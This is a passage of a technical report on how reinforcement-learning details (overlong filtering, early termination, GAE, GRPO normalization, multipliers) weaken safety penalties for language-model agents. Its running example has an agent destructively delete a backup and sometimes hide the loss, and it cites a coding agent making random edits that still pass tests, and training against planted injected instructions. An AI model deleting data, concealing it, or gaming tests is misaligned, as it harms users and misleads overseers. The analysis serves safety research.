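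Agent developers adopted overlong filtering too. For the coding agent in Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), the filter covers episodes that reach the maximum context, the maximum number of steps or a time limit. The developers' reason was close to a safety concern. An agent may fix a bug within ten steps, then alter random files until it runs out of steps, and still pass the tests. Filtering stops training from rewarding this, but it doesn't punish the random edits. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)* documents a training setup for a coding model that also uses overlong filtering, with a limit of 200 turns and a reward that depends only on tests. Neither setup has a safety penalty, and a developer who added one would also have to exempt it from the filter.

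Suppose the agent deletes the backup at turn 40 and then fails to finish within the 50-turn limit. The monitor records a penalty of −1, but the filter removes all 10,000 tokens from the loss, including those that deleted the backup. If the agent had finished in time, every token would have received a negative advantage in the comparison group from the first section. Training therefore discourages finishing after a deletion but not running out of time after one.

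Golubev and colleagues saw that their overlong episodes often came from an agent repeating itself. They warn that discarding these episodes also removes the examples from which the agent would learn to stop, so it can repeat itself more often, though they give no figures. They instead subtracted a penalty that grew with each turn beyond a threshold.

Research on single answers mostly points the same way:

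- *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, found clear benefits from filtering at a limit of 8,000 tokens. At 20,000, the filter mainly removed unproductive answers, and models trained with it tended to write longer ones.
- In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), training at a limit of 32,000 tokens worked better without the filter.
- *VL Norm* (2025) compared versions of DAPO on a number puzzle and got the longest answers with filtering, probably because masked answers receive no penalty.
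- *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tested a method that trains only on the 8 shortest of 16 answers. Answers grew longer than under DAPO without a length penalty, and the paper's hypothesis is that the model could no longer learn from long wrong answers.

These experiments are about length, so they support the mechanism but don't show how much it would weaken a safety penalty. Filtering is useful when a short limit cuts off many good answers, but a generous limit mostly cuts off bad ones.

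The case for filtering also doesn't apply to recorded harms. We can't tell whether an unfinished answer would have been correct, but the backup is gone whether or not the agent finishes. A developer can therefore drop a truncated episode's task reward and still apply the safety penalty. This requires recording the two separately and assumes that what the monitor flags doesn't depend on how the episode would have ended.

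### Ending the episode at a violation

Some methods end an episode when the agent breaks a rule. The punishment is then the reward that the agent can no longer earn. If an agent earns 1 point per turn over 50 turns, it loses 45 points for a violation at turn 5 but only 5 for one at turn 45. If it earns a single point on completion, it loses that point whenever it is stopped. Discounting makes the completion reward count for more as the end approaches, so a late stop is a larger punishment than an early one.

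| Violation at turn | Forfeited, 1 point per turn | Same, discounted at 0.95 | Forfeited, 1 point on completion | Same, discounted at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 17.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 10 | 7.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 45 | 5 | 4.3 | 1 | 0.77 |

The completion columns are for an agent that would otherwise have succeeded. With no added penalty, an episode that ends at a violation scores 0, the same as a harmless failure.

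Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, address this by adding a final reward $r_e$ when a violation ends the episode. They proved that, in environments without randomness, the best policy is the same as in the original constrained problem if $r_e$ is lower than the best safe return minus the most an unsafe policy can collect up to its violation. Suppose a violation brings a bonus of 8 points in the task that pays 1 point per turn. With a violation at turn 5, the agent would end with 13 points instead of 50, so ending the episode is enough to deter it. At turn 45 it would end with 53, so $r_e$ must be below −3. A fixed penalty is thus needed most for late violations. It is also needed when the remaining rewards are negative, because the agent could otherwise avoid them by ending the episode.

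Sun and colleagues tested the approach in simulated mazes with lava. Their agent succeeded in 10 of 10 runs on the easy version and 8 of 10 on the hard one. A standard method that adjusts a multiplier on violations succeeded in 3 easy runs and 1 hard run. Their agent also had a recurrent network that summarizes its recent steps, so the gain isn't due to early termination alone. In other navigation tasks, a lower $r_e$ led to fewer violations but also less task reward.

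Ending every episode at the first violation can prevent learning. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot with more than 60 constraints on its movements, and it earned no reward when any violation ended the episode. They suspect that an untrained robot always breaks some constraint, so it never gets useful feedback. Their own method ends future rewards with a probability $\delta$ that rises with the severity of the violation, so $1-\delta$ plays the same role as the continuation probability that Milosevic and colleagues use.

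On flat ground, the robot's average total reward was 683, and it exceeded its torque limit 0.5 percent of the time. The comparison method, which penalizes constraint costs directly, reached 593 and had violations 8 percent of the time. On a real robot crossing stairs, a slope and a platform, the first method succeeded in 79 percent of attempts, and torque violations again occurred 0.5 percent of the time. The robot's task has no natural last step, so if training bootstraps at the time limit, a violation late in an episode still puts future reward at risk.

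In a task with a real end, by contrast, a violation can lose the agent less the later it occurs. If $\delta$ is 0.25 in the task that pays 1 point per turn, a violation loses 11.5 points at turn 5 but 1.5 at turn 45. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) notes that, in general, the optimal policy keeps violations that gain more reward than the risk of termination takes away. The method has a further weakness in tasks with several phases. As *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) explains, it measures each violation of a constraint against the largest ones anywhere in the task, so a violation that matters in a delicate late phase can count as minor because larger ones occurred earlier.

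Early termination also keeps the agent from learning what to do after a violation. Sun and colleagues describe a task that requires crossing a forbidden zone once, which the cost limit allows. An agent whose episodes end at the first violation never learns to act on the other side. In the running example, an agent stopped at every deletion would get no practice at restoring the backup or reporting the loss. Chane-Sane and colleagues avoid part of this problem by reducing the rewards without resetting the environment, so the robot keeps acting and can learn to recover.

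## Advantage estimation and which actions receive the blame

Once an episode with a penalty enters training, the advantage estimates determine which actions the penalty discourages. With common settings, PPO applies the observed penalty mainly to the steps just before it and relies on the critic to account for it at earlier steps. GRPO applies the penalty equally to every token in the episode.

### How GAE passes a penalty back

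GAE starts from the temporal-difference error, which compares the critic's prediction before a step with the reward and the prediction after it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

This error is already a rough estimate of the advantage, but it relies on the critic for everything after the current step. Adding the next error brings in another observed reward, because the prediction in the middle cancels:

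$$\delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 \hat V(s_{t+2}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

Adding up $k$ errors in this way gives the $k$-step estimate. Short estimates inherit the critic's mistakes, while long ones include the randomness of everything that happened later. GAE averages them all. As Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write it, the $k$-step estimate has weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$, and the estimate that runs to the end of the episode takes the remaining weight. The error $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate longer than $l$ steps, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$. The average is therefore

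$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

A penalty $k$ steps ahead enters only the temporal-difference error $\delta_{t+k}$, so it contributes to the current action's advantage estimate with weight $(\gamma\lambda)^k$, apart from any effect through the critic's predictions. When $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the next reward and the critic's predictions for the current and next states. When $\lambda = 1$, it is the whole observed return minus the prediction for the current state.

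A common setup for language models is $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. If each turn in the running example is one step, the action at turn 10 receives $0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$ of the penalty at turn 40. If each token is a step, the two are 6,000 steps apart and the weight is about $2 \times 10^{-134}$. Within the deletion turn, the penalty falls on the last token, and a token 100 positions earlier receives 0.6 percent of it. If the model decides on the deletion early in its response and writes the command at the end, the decision receives almost none of the penalty directly.

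### What the critic carries

An accurate critic makes up for this decay. In the example, it predicts 0.95 before turn 10, 0.9 while the agent holds the deletion rights, and 1 after turn 40, when only the success remains. The error at turn 10 is therefore −0.05. The errors at turns 11 to 39 are zero, and the error at turn 40 is −0.9 if the agent deletes the backup and +0.1 if it doesn't. With turns as steps, the estimate for taking the rights is

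$$\text{deletion: } -0.05 + 0.21 \times (-0.9) \approx -0.24$$

$$\text{no deletion: } -0.05 + 0.21 \times 0.1 \approx -0.03$$

The average over ten such episodes is −0.05, the correct advantage. At $\lambda = 1$ the average is the same, but nine of the ten estimates are positive, as in the first section. With a good critic, a lower $\lambda$ makes the blame more consistent, because taking the rights counts as a mistake in all ten episodes.

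If the critic has rarely seen the harm and predicts 1 everywhere, taking the rights receives an advantage estimate of −0.21 in the episode with the deletion and 0 in the other nine, or about −0.02 on average. Leaving the rights alone receives 0. The estimated difference between the two choices is therefore only about a fifth of the correct difference, which is 0.1. When each token is a step, the estimated difference is practically zero.

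Most critics will fall between these cases. If the critic lowers its prediction by $\hat d$ when the agent holds the rights, the average difference between the two choices, with $\gamma = 1$ and the penalty $k$ steps away, is

$$(1-\lambda^k)\,\hat d + \lambda^k \times 0.1$$

The first term comes from the critic and the second from the observed penalties. At $\lambda = 0.95$ per token, the advantage estimate for turn 10 depends only on the critic.

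Critics may not be accurate enough to assign blame to the right actions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested whether PPO critics detect changes in a mathematical solution's chance of success. They estimated the true chance at several points in each answer by sampling many continuations. The critic got the direction of change right 50.34 percent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91 percent at the last, about the same as random guessing. In one answer, a false claim cut the chance of success by 0.992, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

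The proposed remedy is a critic that adds up a contribution from each token instead of predicting every value separately. In a test with a fixed policy, this critic was right 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 50.7 percent for a standard critic with the same loss. Yet training with it raised overall mathematics scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points on two models, so an imperfect critic can still help. But correct and incorrect solutions are both common in this kind of training, while a harm that occurs once in 10,000 episodes gives the critic far fewer examples to learn from.

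### Separate settings for critic and policy

The same decay can slow the critic's training. The critic's usual target is its old prediction plus the GAE estimate, so at $\lambda = 0.95$ per token, the target at turn 11 consists almost entirely of the critic's old predictions. Each round of training carries the penalty's effect back roughly 20 tokens, so covering 6,000 tokens would take about 300 rounds if the critic had to learn each prediction separately. A neural network can generalize between predictions, so it may need fewer.

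*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as one of two causes of PPO's failure on long mathematical answers. The other is that developers often initialize the critic from a reward model, which scores incomplete answers too low. This made early tokens look better than they were, and the model learned to write shorter answers. The paper's method, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on answers from a fixed policy. It then uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets and 0.95 for the policy's advantages. With $\lambda = 1$, the critic learns directly from each answer's final score. In the running example, its targets between turns 10 and 40 would be 0 in episodes with a deletion and 1 in the others, so it could learn the correct average of 0.9.

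On AIME problems, with answers of up to about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6, GRPO 35.8 and VC-PPO 41.9. VC-PPO without separate $\lambda$ settings for the critic and policy scored 29.4. Another test with $\lambda = 1$ for both gave the same score, so the comparison may not show what happens when the critic's targets decay. The policy does benefit from some decay, since VC-PPO scored 41.3 with the policy's $\lambda$ at 0.95 and 41.9 at 0.99.

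Yuan and colleagues argue that any value function can be used to compute the policy's advantages without adding bias. But their derivation removes only the prediction for the current state and leaves predictions for later states in the estimate. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) note in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that errors in these later predictions bias the advantages whenever $\lambda$ is below 1. When the harm is rare, this bias accounts for the blame missing at turn 10.

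### Adapting λ to length

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept the critic at $\lambda = 1$ but let the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the answer's length $L$ in tokens:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

At the first token, a reward on the last token then has a weight of about $(1-1/\alpha L)^L \approx e^{-1/\alpha}$, whatever the length. Papers have used very different values of $\alpha$. The last two columns below show the results for an episode of 10,000 tokens.

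| $\alpha$ | Tested by | $e^{-1/\alpha}$ | $\lambda$ for 10,000 tokens | Weight over 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | *VAPO* | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.998 | 0.000006 |
| 0.1 | Wei and colleagues | 0.000045 | 0.999 | 0.0025 |
| 0.4 | Qi and colleagues | 0.082 | 0.99975 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | Wei and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.9998 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | Wei and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.99993 | 0.67 |

*VAPO* scored 60 on the 2024 AIME with all its techniques, 45 without the adaptive $\lambda$ and 33 without separate $\lambda$ settings for the critic and policy. But with the coefficient in its formula for $\lambda$ set to 0.05, the final reward still has almost no direct effect on the early tokens. For answers shorter than 400 tokens, the formula gives a $\lambda$ below 0.95. The early tokens must therefore still get their signal from the critic, so the improvement can't come from carrying the final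 reward directly to the start of the answer.

Qi and colleagues found that $\alpha = 0.4$ gave the best trade-off in a test on 1,460 mathematics problems, but they compared it only with fixed values of 0.99 and 1. The model fit the training problems fastest at 0.99, then got worse on held-out ones. At 1 it avoided this decline but learned more slowly.

Wei and colleagues compared three values of $\alpha$ and found that the choice depends on how many episodes go into each update. In mathematics, GRPO overtook PPO with $\alpha = 0.1$ at 1,024 episodes per update but only tied with PPO when $\alpha$ was 0.5 or 1.5. For agents trained to work in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, PPO with $\alpha$ at 0.5 or 1.5 beat GRPO by up to 5.9 points at 128 and 512 episodes per update, and all three methods tied at 2,048. The terminal results come from a single training run per setting.

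All these language-model experiments measure task reward, such as correct answers or passed tests, and none includes a safety penalty. They support the account of how signals travel through long episodes, but they don't show which $\alpha$ would best teach an agent to avoid a rare harm. The critic is likely to be least accurate for rare harms, so a larger $\alpha$ may be worth the extra noise.

Qi and colleagues also found that restricting the critic's predictions to the possible range of returns stabilized training. In the running example, that range would have to extend down to −1, because a critic limited to values between 0 and 1 couldn't predict a negative return. They also found that explained variance, a common measure of critic quality, can approach its maximum while training remains unstable. This happens when the critic's targets contain its own predictions, so a high score isn't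 evidence that the critic has learned about the harm.

The critic can also use information that the policy doesn't have. Qi and colleagues gave their critic reference answers, which sped up learning, though the model also began to overfit sooner on the small problem set. In the example, a developer could tell the critic which file is the only backup. According to Wei and colleagues, using such information in a baseline adds no bias if the information is independent of the agent's next action, given the current state. The identity of the backup meets this condition, but a record of what the agent later deleted does not.

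### Blame spread over the whole episode

GRPO has the opposite problem. In the comparison group from the first section, every token of the episode with the deletion received an advantage of −1. The deletion in turn 10 got its full share of the penalty, but 98 percent of the tokens that training discouraged were outside that turn, mostly in harmless turns.

Over enough episodes these mistakes average out. Suppose that after a deletion the agent reports the loss 90 percent of the time and hides it otherwise, and the episode gets an advantage of −1 either way. If a single parameter, the log-odds of reporting, controls this choice, each episode with a report pushes it down by 0.1 and each episode without one pushes it up by 0.9, so nine reports and one concealment cancel. But in a batch with only three deletions, there is a 73 percent chance that the agent reported all three, in which case training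 makes reporting less likely.

GRPO thus avoids the critic's bias, but its updates are noisier, and the noise grows with the length of the episode. Wei and colleagues measured this noise as the variance of GRPO's updates divided by the squared size of the average update. On a simulated running robot, the ratio rose from 144 for 5-step episodes to 4,032 for 200-step episodes. A larger batch reduces the noise, but it can't separate the deletion from the harmless turns within one episode, and rare harms may still appear only a few times in a large batch.

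### Credit for individual turns

Several methods published in 2026 add a signal for each turn to GRPO's signal for the whole episode. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, measure whether each tool call brings a search agent closer to the known correct answer. After every call, a frozen copy of the initial model computes how probable that answer is, given the transcript so far. If $\bar\ell_k$ is the average log-probability per token of the answer after $k$ calls, the value of that point is

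$$V_k = \log\frac{-\bar\ell_0 + \epsilon}{-\bar\ell_k + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The credit for a call is the change in this value, so halving the remaining gap earns about $\log 2$. Because a search may help only once the agent opens one of the results, each call also shares in the progress of the next two. Tao and colleagues add this credit to the usual GRPO advantage.

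On BrowseComp-Plus, which tests long searches through a fixed collection of documents, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 7.2 before training, 30.0 with GRPO and 35.6 with TRACE. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 36.4 with GRPO and 42.6 with TRACE. The longest look-ahead tested lowered the smaller model's score to 28.9. Most of these results come from single training runs.

TRACE scores each turn by its progress on the task, so it could reward an unsafe step. If the agent gave itself access to a restricted folder and found the answer there, that turn would receive positive credit. Harmlessness also has no single reference answer whose probability a model could track, so a safety version would need a different measure, such as the estimated probability of a later violation.

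*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which builds on an earlier method, GiGPO. When several episodes of the same task reach the same observation, GiGPO compares the returns that followed each choice. GACA mixes this local comparison with the GRPO advantage for the whole episode. The local comparison gets a weight of

$$\min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1)$$

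where $c_t$ is how improbable the response was, per token, relative to the average response in that episode. An unusual decision therefore gets more local credit than a routine one.

In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GACA had a success rate of 96.9 percent. The rate was 93.1 percent with the best fixed mixture, 88.5 percent with the weights randomly shuffled within each episode, 85.9 percent with only the episode signal, and 84.6 percent with only the local signal. The GACA figure comes from the best checkpoint of a single trained model.

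Local comparison could help with turn 10 if some episodes in the group take the deletion rights and others, at the same point, do not. But in nine of ten cases the agent takes the rights and deletes nothing, so the return is the same as if it had not taken them. One remedy is to pool what followed the same step in different episodes. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this in *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* and report success rates 3.4 points higher than GiGPO's on ALFWorld and 5.9 points higher on WebShop, a shopping simulation. With ten such episodes to pool, the average would show the expected loss of 0.1. But long transcripts seldom repeat exactly, so there may be few matches when an agent works with real files. GACA also gives the turn less local credit if the agent habitually takes the rights, because the action then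 has a high probability.

*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) would remove the local blame for the deletion. The method measures how much more probable an action becomes when the model is given the outcome of the episode, and uses this to reweight returns before comparing them locally. Chakrabarti and Indurthi report success rates of 96.4 percent on ALFWorld and 79.4 percent on WebShop, with a model the same size as the one in the GACA test. To protect useful actions from noise, the method sets all negative local credit to zero in successful episodes. The running example is a successful episode, so only the signal for the whole episode would count against the deletion. A developer who added a safety penalty to this method would have to exempt violations from the rule.

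### Where to place the penalty

A developer can subtract the penalty at the turn where the harm occurs or add it to the final score. The choice makes no difference in plain GRPO, which uses only the total reward. But in the *DeepSeekMath* variant that credits each token only with later rewards, a penalty at the end would also count against turns 41 to 50.

With GAE, the effect of placement depends on the critic. The table shows the advantages in the episode with the deletion, where each turn is one step, $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. The uninformed critic always predicts 1.

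| Action | Uninformed critic, penalty at turn 40 | Uninformed critic, penalty at turn 50 | Accurate critic, either placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes deletion rights (turn 10) | −0.21 | −0.13 | −0.24 |
| Deletes the backup (turn 40) | −1 | −0.60 | −0.90 |
| Continues the task (turn 45) | 0 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Finishes the task (turn 50) | 0 | −1 | 0 |

An accurate critic lowers its prediction from 0.9 to 0 as soon as the deletion appears in the transcript, even if the penalty comes ten turns later. With an uninformed critic, a penalty at the end discourages finishing the task more than it discourages deleting the backup. If each token is a step, the 2,000 tokens between the deletion and the end reduce the deletion's direct penalty to about $3 \times 10^{-45}$.

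Placing the penalty at the unsafe turn is therefore the better default when a monitor can identify that turn. GACA's experiments do this for a simpler kind of mistake, subtracting 0.1 from the score of the response that contained an invalid action. The monitor doesn't have to detect the harm immediately, because training computes advantages only after the episode ends. If a final check finds that the backup is missing, the developer can search the log for the command that deleted it and assign the penalty to turn 40.

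Placing the penalty correctly is harder when the harm results from several actions that are harmless on their own. In that case, penalizing the last of them can be as arbitrary as penalizing the final turn. Correct placement also gives the deletion the full penalty but does little to discourage taking the rights at turn 10. Any blame for that action still has to propagate back 30 turns or come from the critic.

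## How reward normalization changes the size of a penalty

Most training code rescales rewards, advantages or losses before it updates the policy, usually to keep training stable. This can shrink a penalty or make its size irrelevant, so setting the penalty for the deletion at 1 doesn't by itself determine how strongly it affects training.

### Running reward scaling and clipping

PPO code for simulated robots often divides rewards by a running standard deviation. It keeps a discounted sum of the rewards so far in each episode, $u_t = \gamma u_{t-1} + r_t$, and tracks the standard deviation $\sigma_u$ of that sum over all steps of training. Each reward then becomes

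$$\tilde r_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r_t}{\sigma_u},\ -b,\ b\right)$$

where the bound $b$ is 10 by default in Stable Baselines, the software library that Nota and Thomas examined.

The division preserves the ratio between the penalty and the reward for success, but it makes the scaled penalty grow more slowly than the original penalty. Suppose the agent deletes the backup in one of ten episodes, each turn is one step and $\gamma = 1$. With a penalty of 1, $\sigma_u$ is 0.195, so success counts as +5.1 and the deletion as −5.1. With a penalty of 2, $\sigma_u$ rises to 0.315, so success counts as +3.2 and the deletion as −6.3. Doubling the penalty increases the scaled penalty by only about a quarter and reduces the scaled reward for success by more than a third.

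Clipping matters most when the harm is rare. If deletions are too rare to affect $\sigma_u$, $\sigma_u$ stays at about 0.14, and the bound of 10 corresponds to an original reward of 1.4. A developer who raised the penalty to 4.7 to make up for discounting would get the effect of a penalty of only 1.4. With tokens as steps, $\sigma_u$ would be about 0.01, and clipping would make any penalty above 0.1 the same size as the reward for success.

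PPO implementations also commonly standardize advantages, usually across an entire batch, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes. Batch standardization can't restore the part of a penalty that clipping removed, but it does cancel any constant factor in the rewards. The running scale therefore matters mainly for the critic, whose targets it keeps in a manageable range.

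### Averaging a penalty over the episode

Some reward designs charge the average cost per step instead of the total:

$$\bar c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t$$

The penalty for one deletion is then 0.2 in a 5-turn episode and 0.02 in a 50-turn episode. The agent can also halve the penalty in the 50-turn episode by working harmlessly for another 50 turns. A limit on average cost has the same weakness, since a limit of 0.02 per turn allows one deletion in 50 turns and two in 100.

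An average works for harms that are naturally rates, such as the share of time that Chane-Sane and colleagues' robot exceeded its torque limit, but not for a lost backup. Another 50 turns of good behavior would lower the average penalty without restoring the backup.

### Dividing the loss by response length

As the first section noted, the original GRPO loss divides each output's contribution by its length. For a group of $G$ outputs, and leaving out the clip, it maximizes

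$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\frac{\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_{i,t}}{G\,L_i}$$

where $L_i$ is the number of tokens in output $i$. In a group of eight, an advantage of −2.65 gives each token −0.00033 if the violating episode has 1,000 tokens and a tenth of that, −0.000033, if it has 10,000.

Liu, Chen and colleagues call this a length bias. It favors short answers among correct ones and long answers among incorrect ones, because a longer wrong answer spreads the same penalty over more tokens. This bias may partly explain why responses grow longer during reasoning training, which many read as a sign of improving reasoning. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length and by the group's standard deviation. It stopped the model from writing ever longer wrong answers, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained with their full recipe scored 43.3 percent on the 2024 AIME.

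Like GRPO, all the open-source PPO implementations for language models that Liu, Chen and colleagues examined divide by response length, although PPO's objective doesn't call for it. They suspect the habit carried over from pretraining, where texts are packed into contexts of a fixed length. A survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, includes this division in its general gradient for post-training methods.

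*RL in Name Only?* (2025) links the growth in length to negative examples. It found that training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training only on correct ones. A safety penalty is also a negative signal, so among episodes with a deletion, this loss discourages the long ones least. But the bias doesn't explain all the effects of negative examples, since *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on positive and negative examples and found the same performance trends with and without the bias.

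*DAPO*, like Yin and colleagues, divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead:

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\frac{\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_{i,t}}{L_1+\dots+L_G}$$

Its developers had noticed that very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition, which the per-output average barely punished. The change raised the AIME score only from 41 to 42, but they report more stable training and healthier growth in answer length.

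This token-level loss divides every token's contribution by the total number of tokens in the group, so a long episode still weakens the push on each token. Suppose the other seven episodes have 1,000 tokens each. Lengthening the violating episode from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens changes the push on each of its tokens from −0.00033 to −0.00016. That is roughly half, whereas the original loss cuts the push to a tenth. With Dr. GRPO, the push per token doesn't depend on episode length.

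### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO's other division can make the size of the penalty irrelevant. Suppose eight episodes start from the same prompt and all finish the task, and one of them also deletes the backup. With a penalty of $w$, seven episodes have a total reward of 1 and the eighth has $1-w$. The mean is $1-w/8$ and the standard deviation is $w\sqrt{7}/8$, so the violating episode gets an advantage of

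$$\frac{(1-w)-(1-w/8)}{w\sqrt{7}/8} = -\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65$$

When one episode in a group of eight is penalized and the rewards are otherwise equal, normalization cancels the size of the penalty. The penalized episode gets −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 2, and each of the others gets +0.38. The penalized episode's value depends only on the size of the group, and with 64 episodes it would be −7.94. Code that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by 7 instead of 8, gives −2.47 for the group of eight. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) derives the opposite case, in which one reward in eight is slightly higher than the rest and gets +2.47 however small the difference.

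If the one penalized episode had only a trivial fault, such as a formatting slip with a penalty of 0.01, its advantage would also be −2.65. *EFRame* (2025) describes this problem in training on reasoning tasks. When all answers in a group are correct or all are wrong, a secondary reward such as length determines the advantages, and a correct answer can be penalized just for being longer.

The size of the penalty does matter when task success also varies. Suppose four of the eight episodes succeed, including the one with the deletion, and the other four fail harmlessly. The table compares this mixed group with the group of eight successes. The penalty of 0.02 is a penalty of 1 averaged over 50 turns.

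| Penalty | Violating episode, all eight succeed | Violating episode, four succeed | Clean success, four succeed | Harmless failure, four succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −2.65 | +0.97 | +1.01 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −2.65 | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 2 | −2.65 | −1.89 | +1.13 | −0.38 |
| 10 | −2.65 | −2.62 | +0.56 | +0.24 |

With the averaged penalty, training encourages the episode with the deletion almost as much as a clean success. A penalty of 10 increases the standard deviation so much that clean successes and failures get similar normalized rewards, and training encourages even the failures. A very large penalty therefore makes the agent learn less about the task from every group that contains a violation.

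If the agent deletes the backup in all eight episodes, their totals are equal and every advantage is zero. More generally, when $k$ of eight successful episodes contain the deletion, each of those has an advantage of $-\sqrt{(8-k)/k}$, which is −2.65 for one, −1 for four and −0.38 for seven. Each deletion is therefore discouraged less as deletions become more common in the group. An agent that deletes the backup in 90 percent of its episodes produces a group of eight deletions 43 percent of the time, and those groups provide no training signal. Removing the division by the standard deviation wouldn't help, because the difference from the mean is still zero unless the agent leaves the backup alone in at least one episode.

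*DAPO* goes further and discards uninformative groups. Its dynamic sampling draws prompts until every group in the batch contains both correct and incorrect answers. This step raised the AIME score from 42 to 50, the largest gain of any single technique in the paper. But the filter is based on correctness, so if it were applied unchanged to agents, it would discard the group of eight successes, along with the deletion. A developer who adds a safety penalty has to filter on the total reward, or on reward and cost separately.

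Groups like these occur in actual safety training. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) trains tool-using agents with 8 episodes per task and a relative of GRPO that also standardizes rewards within each group. For tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in the environment, the reward combines a utility score $U$ and a safety score $S$:

$$R = 0.25\,U S + 0.25\,S + 0.5\,U$$

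If both scores run from 0 to 1, an unsafe success earns 0.5 and a safe success earns 1. In a group of eight successes with one unsafe episode, normalization gives the unsafe episode a reward of −2.65, and it would do so whatever the size of the original difference. The weights do affect the normalized rewards in a group with both successes and failures, where an unsafe success still earns more than a safe failure, which earns 0.25.

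### Multipliers that cancel

The same division can undermine a Lagrange multiplier, which is supposed to strengthen the penalty until the agent meets its cost limit. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analyzed what happens when a developer combines the reward $R$ and the costs $C_k$ into one signal before normalizing:

$$S = \nu_R R - \sum_k \nu_k C_k$$

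Here $\nu_R$ is the weight on the reward and $\nu_k$ the multiplier on cost $k$. GRPO divides this signal by its standard deviation $\sigma_S$, which itself depends on all the multipliers. Measured against costs that have each been standardized, the effective multiplier is

$$\tilde\nu_k = \nu_k\,\frac{\sigma_{C_k}}{\sigma_S}$$

In the group of eight successes, $\sigma_S$ equals $\nu\sigma_C$, so the effective multiplier is 1 whatever value of $\nu$ the training procedure sets. In the mixed group, raising $\nu$ from 1 to 2 raises the effective weight on the deletion from 0.68 to 1.00 and lowers the effective weight on task success from 1.03 to 0.76, even though the reward weight stays at 1. In a group without deletions, the same change has no effect. Girgis and colleagues describe this coupling, in which adjusting one multiplier changes the influence of the other signals by an amount that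 depends on the group.

Their remedy is to standardize each signal within the group first and apply the multipliers afterward:

$$\hat A_i = \nu_R Z_{R,i} - \sum_k \nu_k Z_{C_k,i}$$

where $Z$ is the standardized signal. The deletion in the group of eight successes now has an advantage of $-2.65\nu$, so a larger multiplier pushes harder. The authors acknowledge that this no longer optimizes the original constrained objective exactly. Standardizing also erases severity. If the only violation in one group costs 1 and the only violation in another costs 10, both get the same standardized value. Girgis and colleagues avoid this problem by using costs that only record whether a violation occurred. Groups in which every episode violates the constraint still provide no signal.

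The first test of the method used a 10-by-10 grid where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or running its battery low, with a limit of 1 percent on each violation rate. Combining the signals before standardizing them drove both rates almost to zero early in training and kept them there, even though the multipliers were small. Standardizing before combining let the rates rise toward the limit, and training was more stable across five runs. In a related test with fixed weights, the combined version avoided lava almost entirely with a lava weight of only 0.01. Combining first made the agent too cautious here, much as it turns a penalty of 0.01 into the full −2.65 in the group of eight successes.

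In a driving test the coupling had the opposite effect. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan four seconds of driving, with 99 percent targets for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area and driving in the right direction. With combined signals, the multiplier for the drivable area rose nearly to its maximum, but compliance stayed below target while progress along the route kept increasing. The results on real scenes, with overall scores on synthetic scenes in the last column, were:

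| Method | Drivable area | Progress | Overall score | Overall, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Signals combined first | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Signals standardized first | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with multipliers and a critic | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Standardizing first improved compliance but reduced progress, and it didn't reach the 99 percent target for the drivable area either. PPO with a critic did slightly better on the synthetic scenes.

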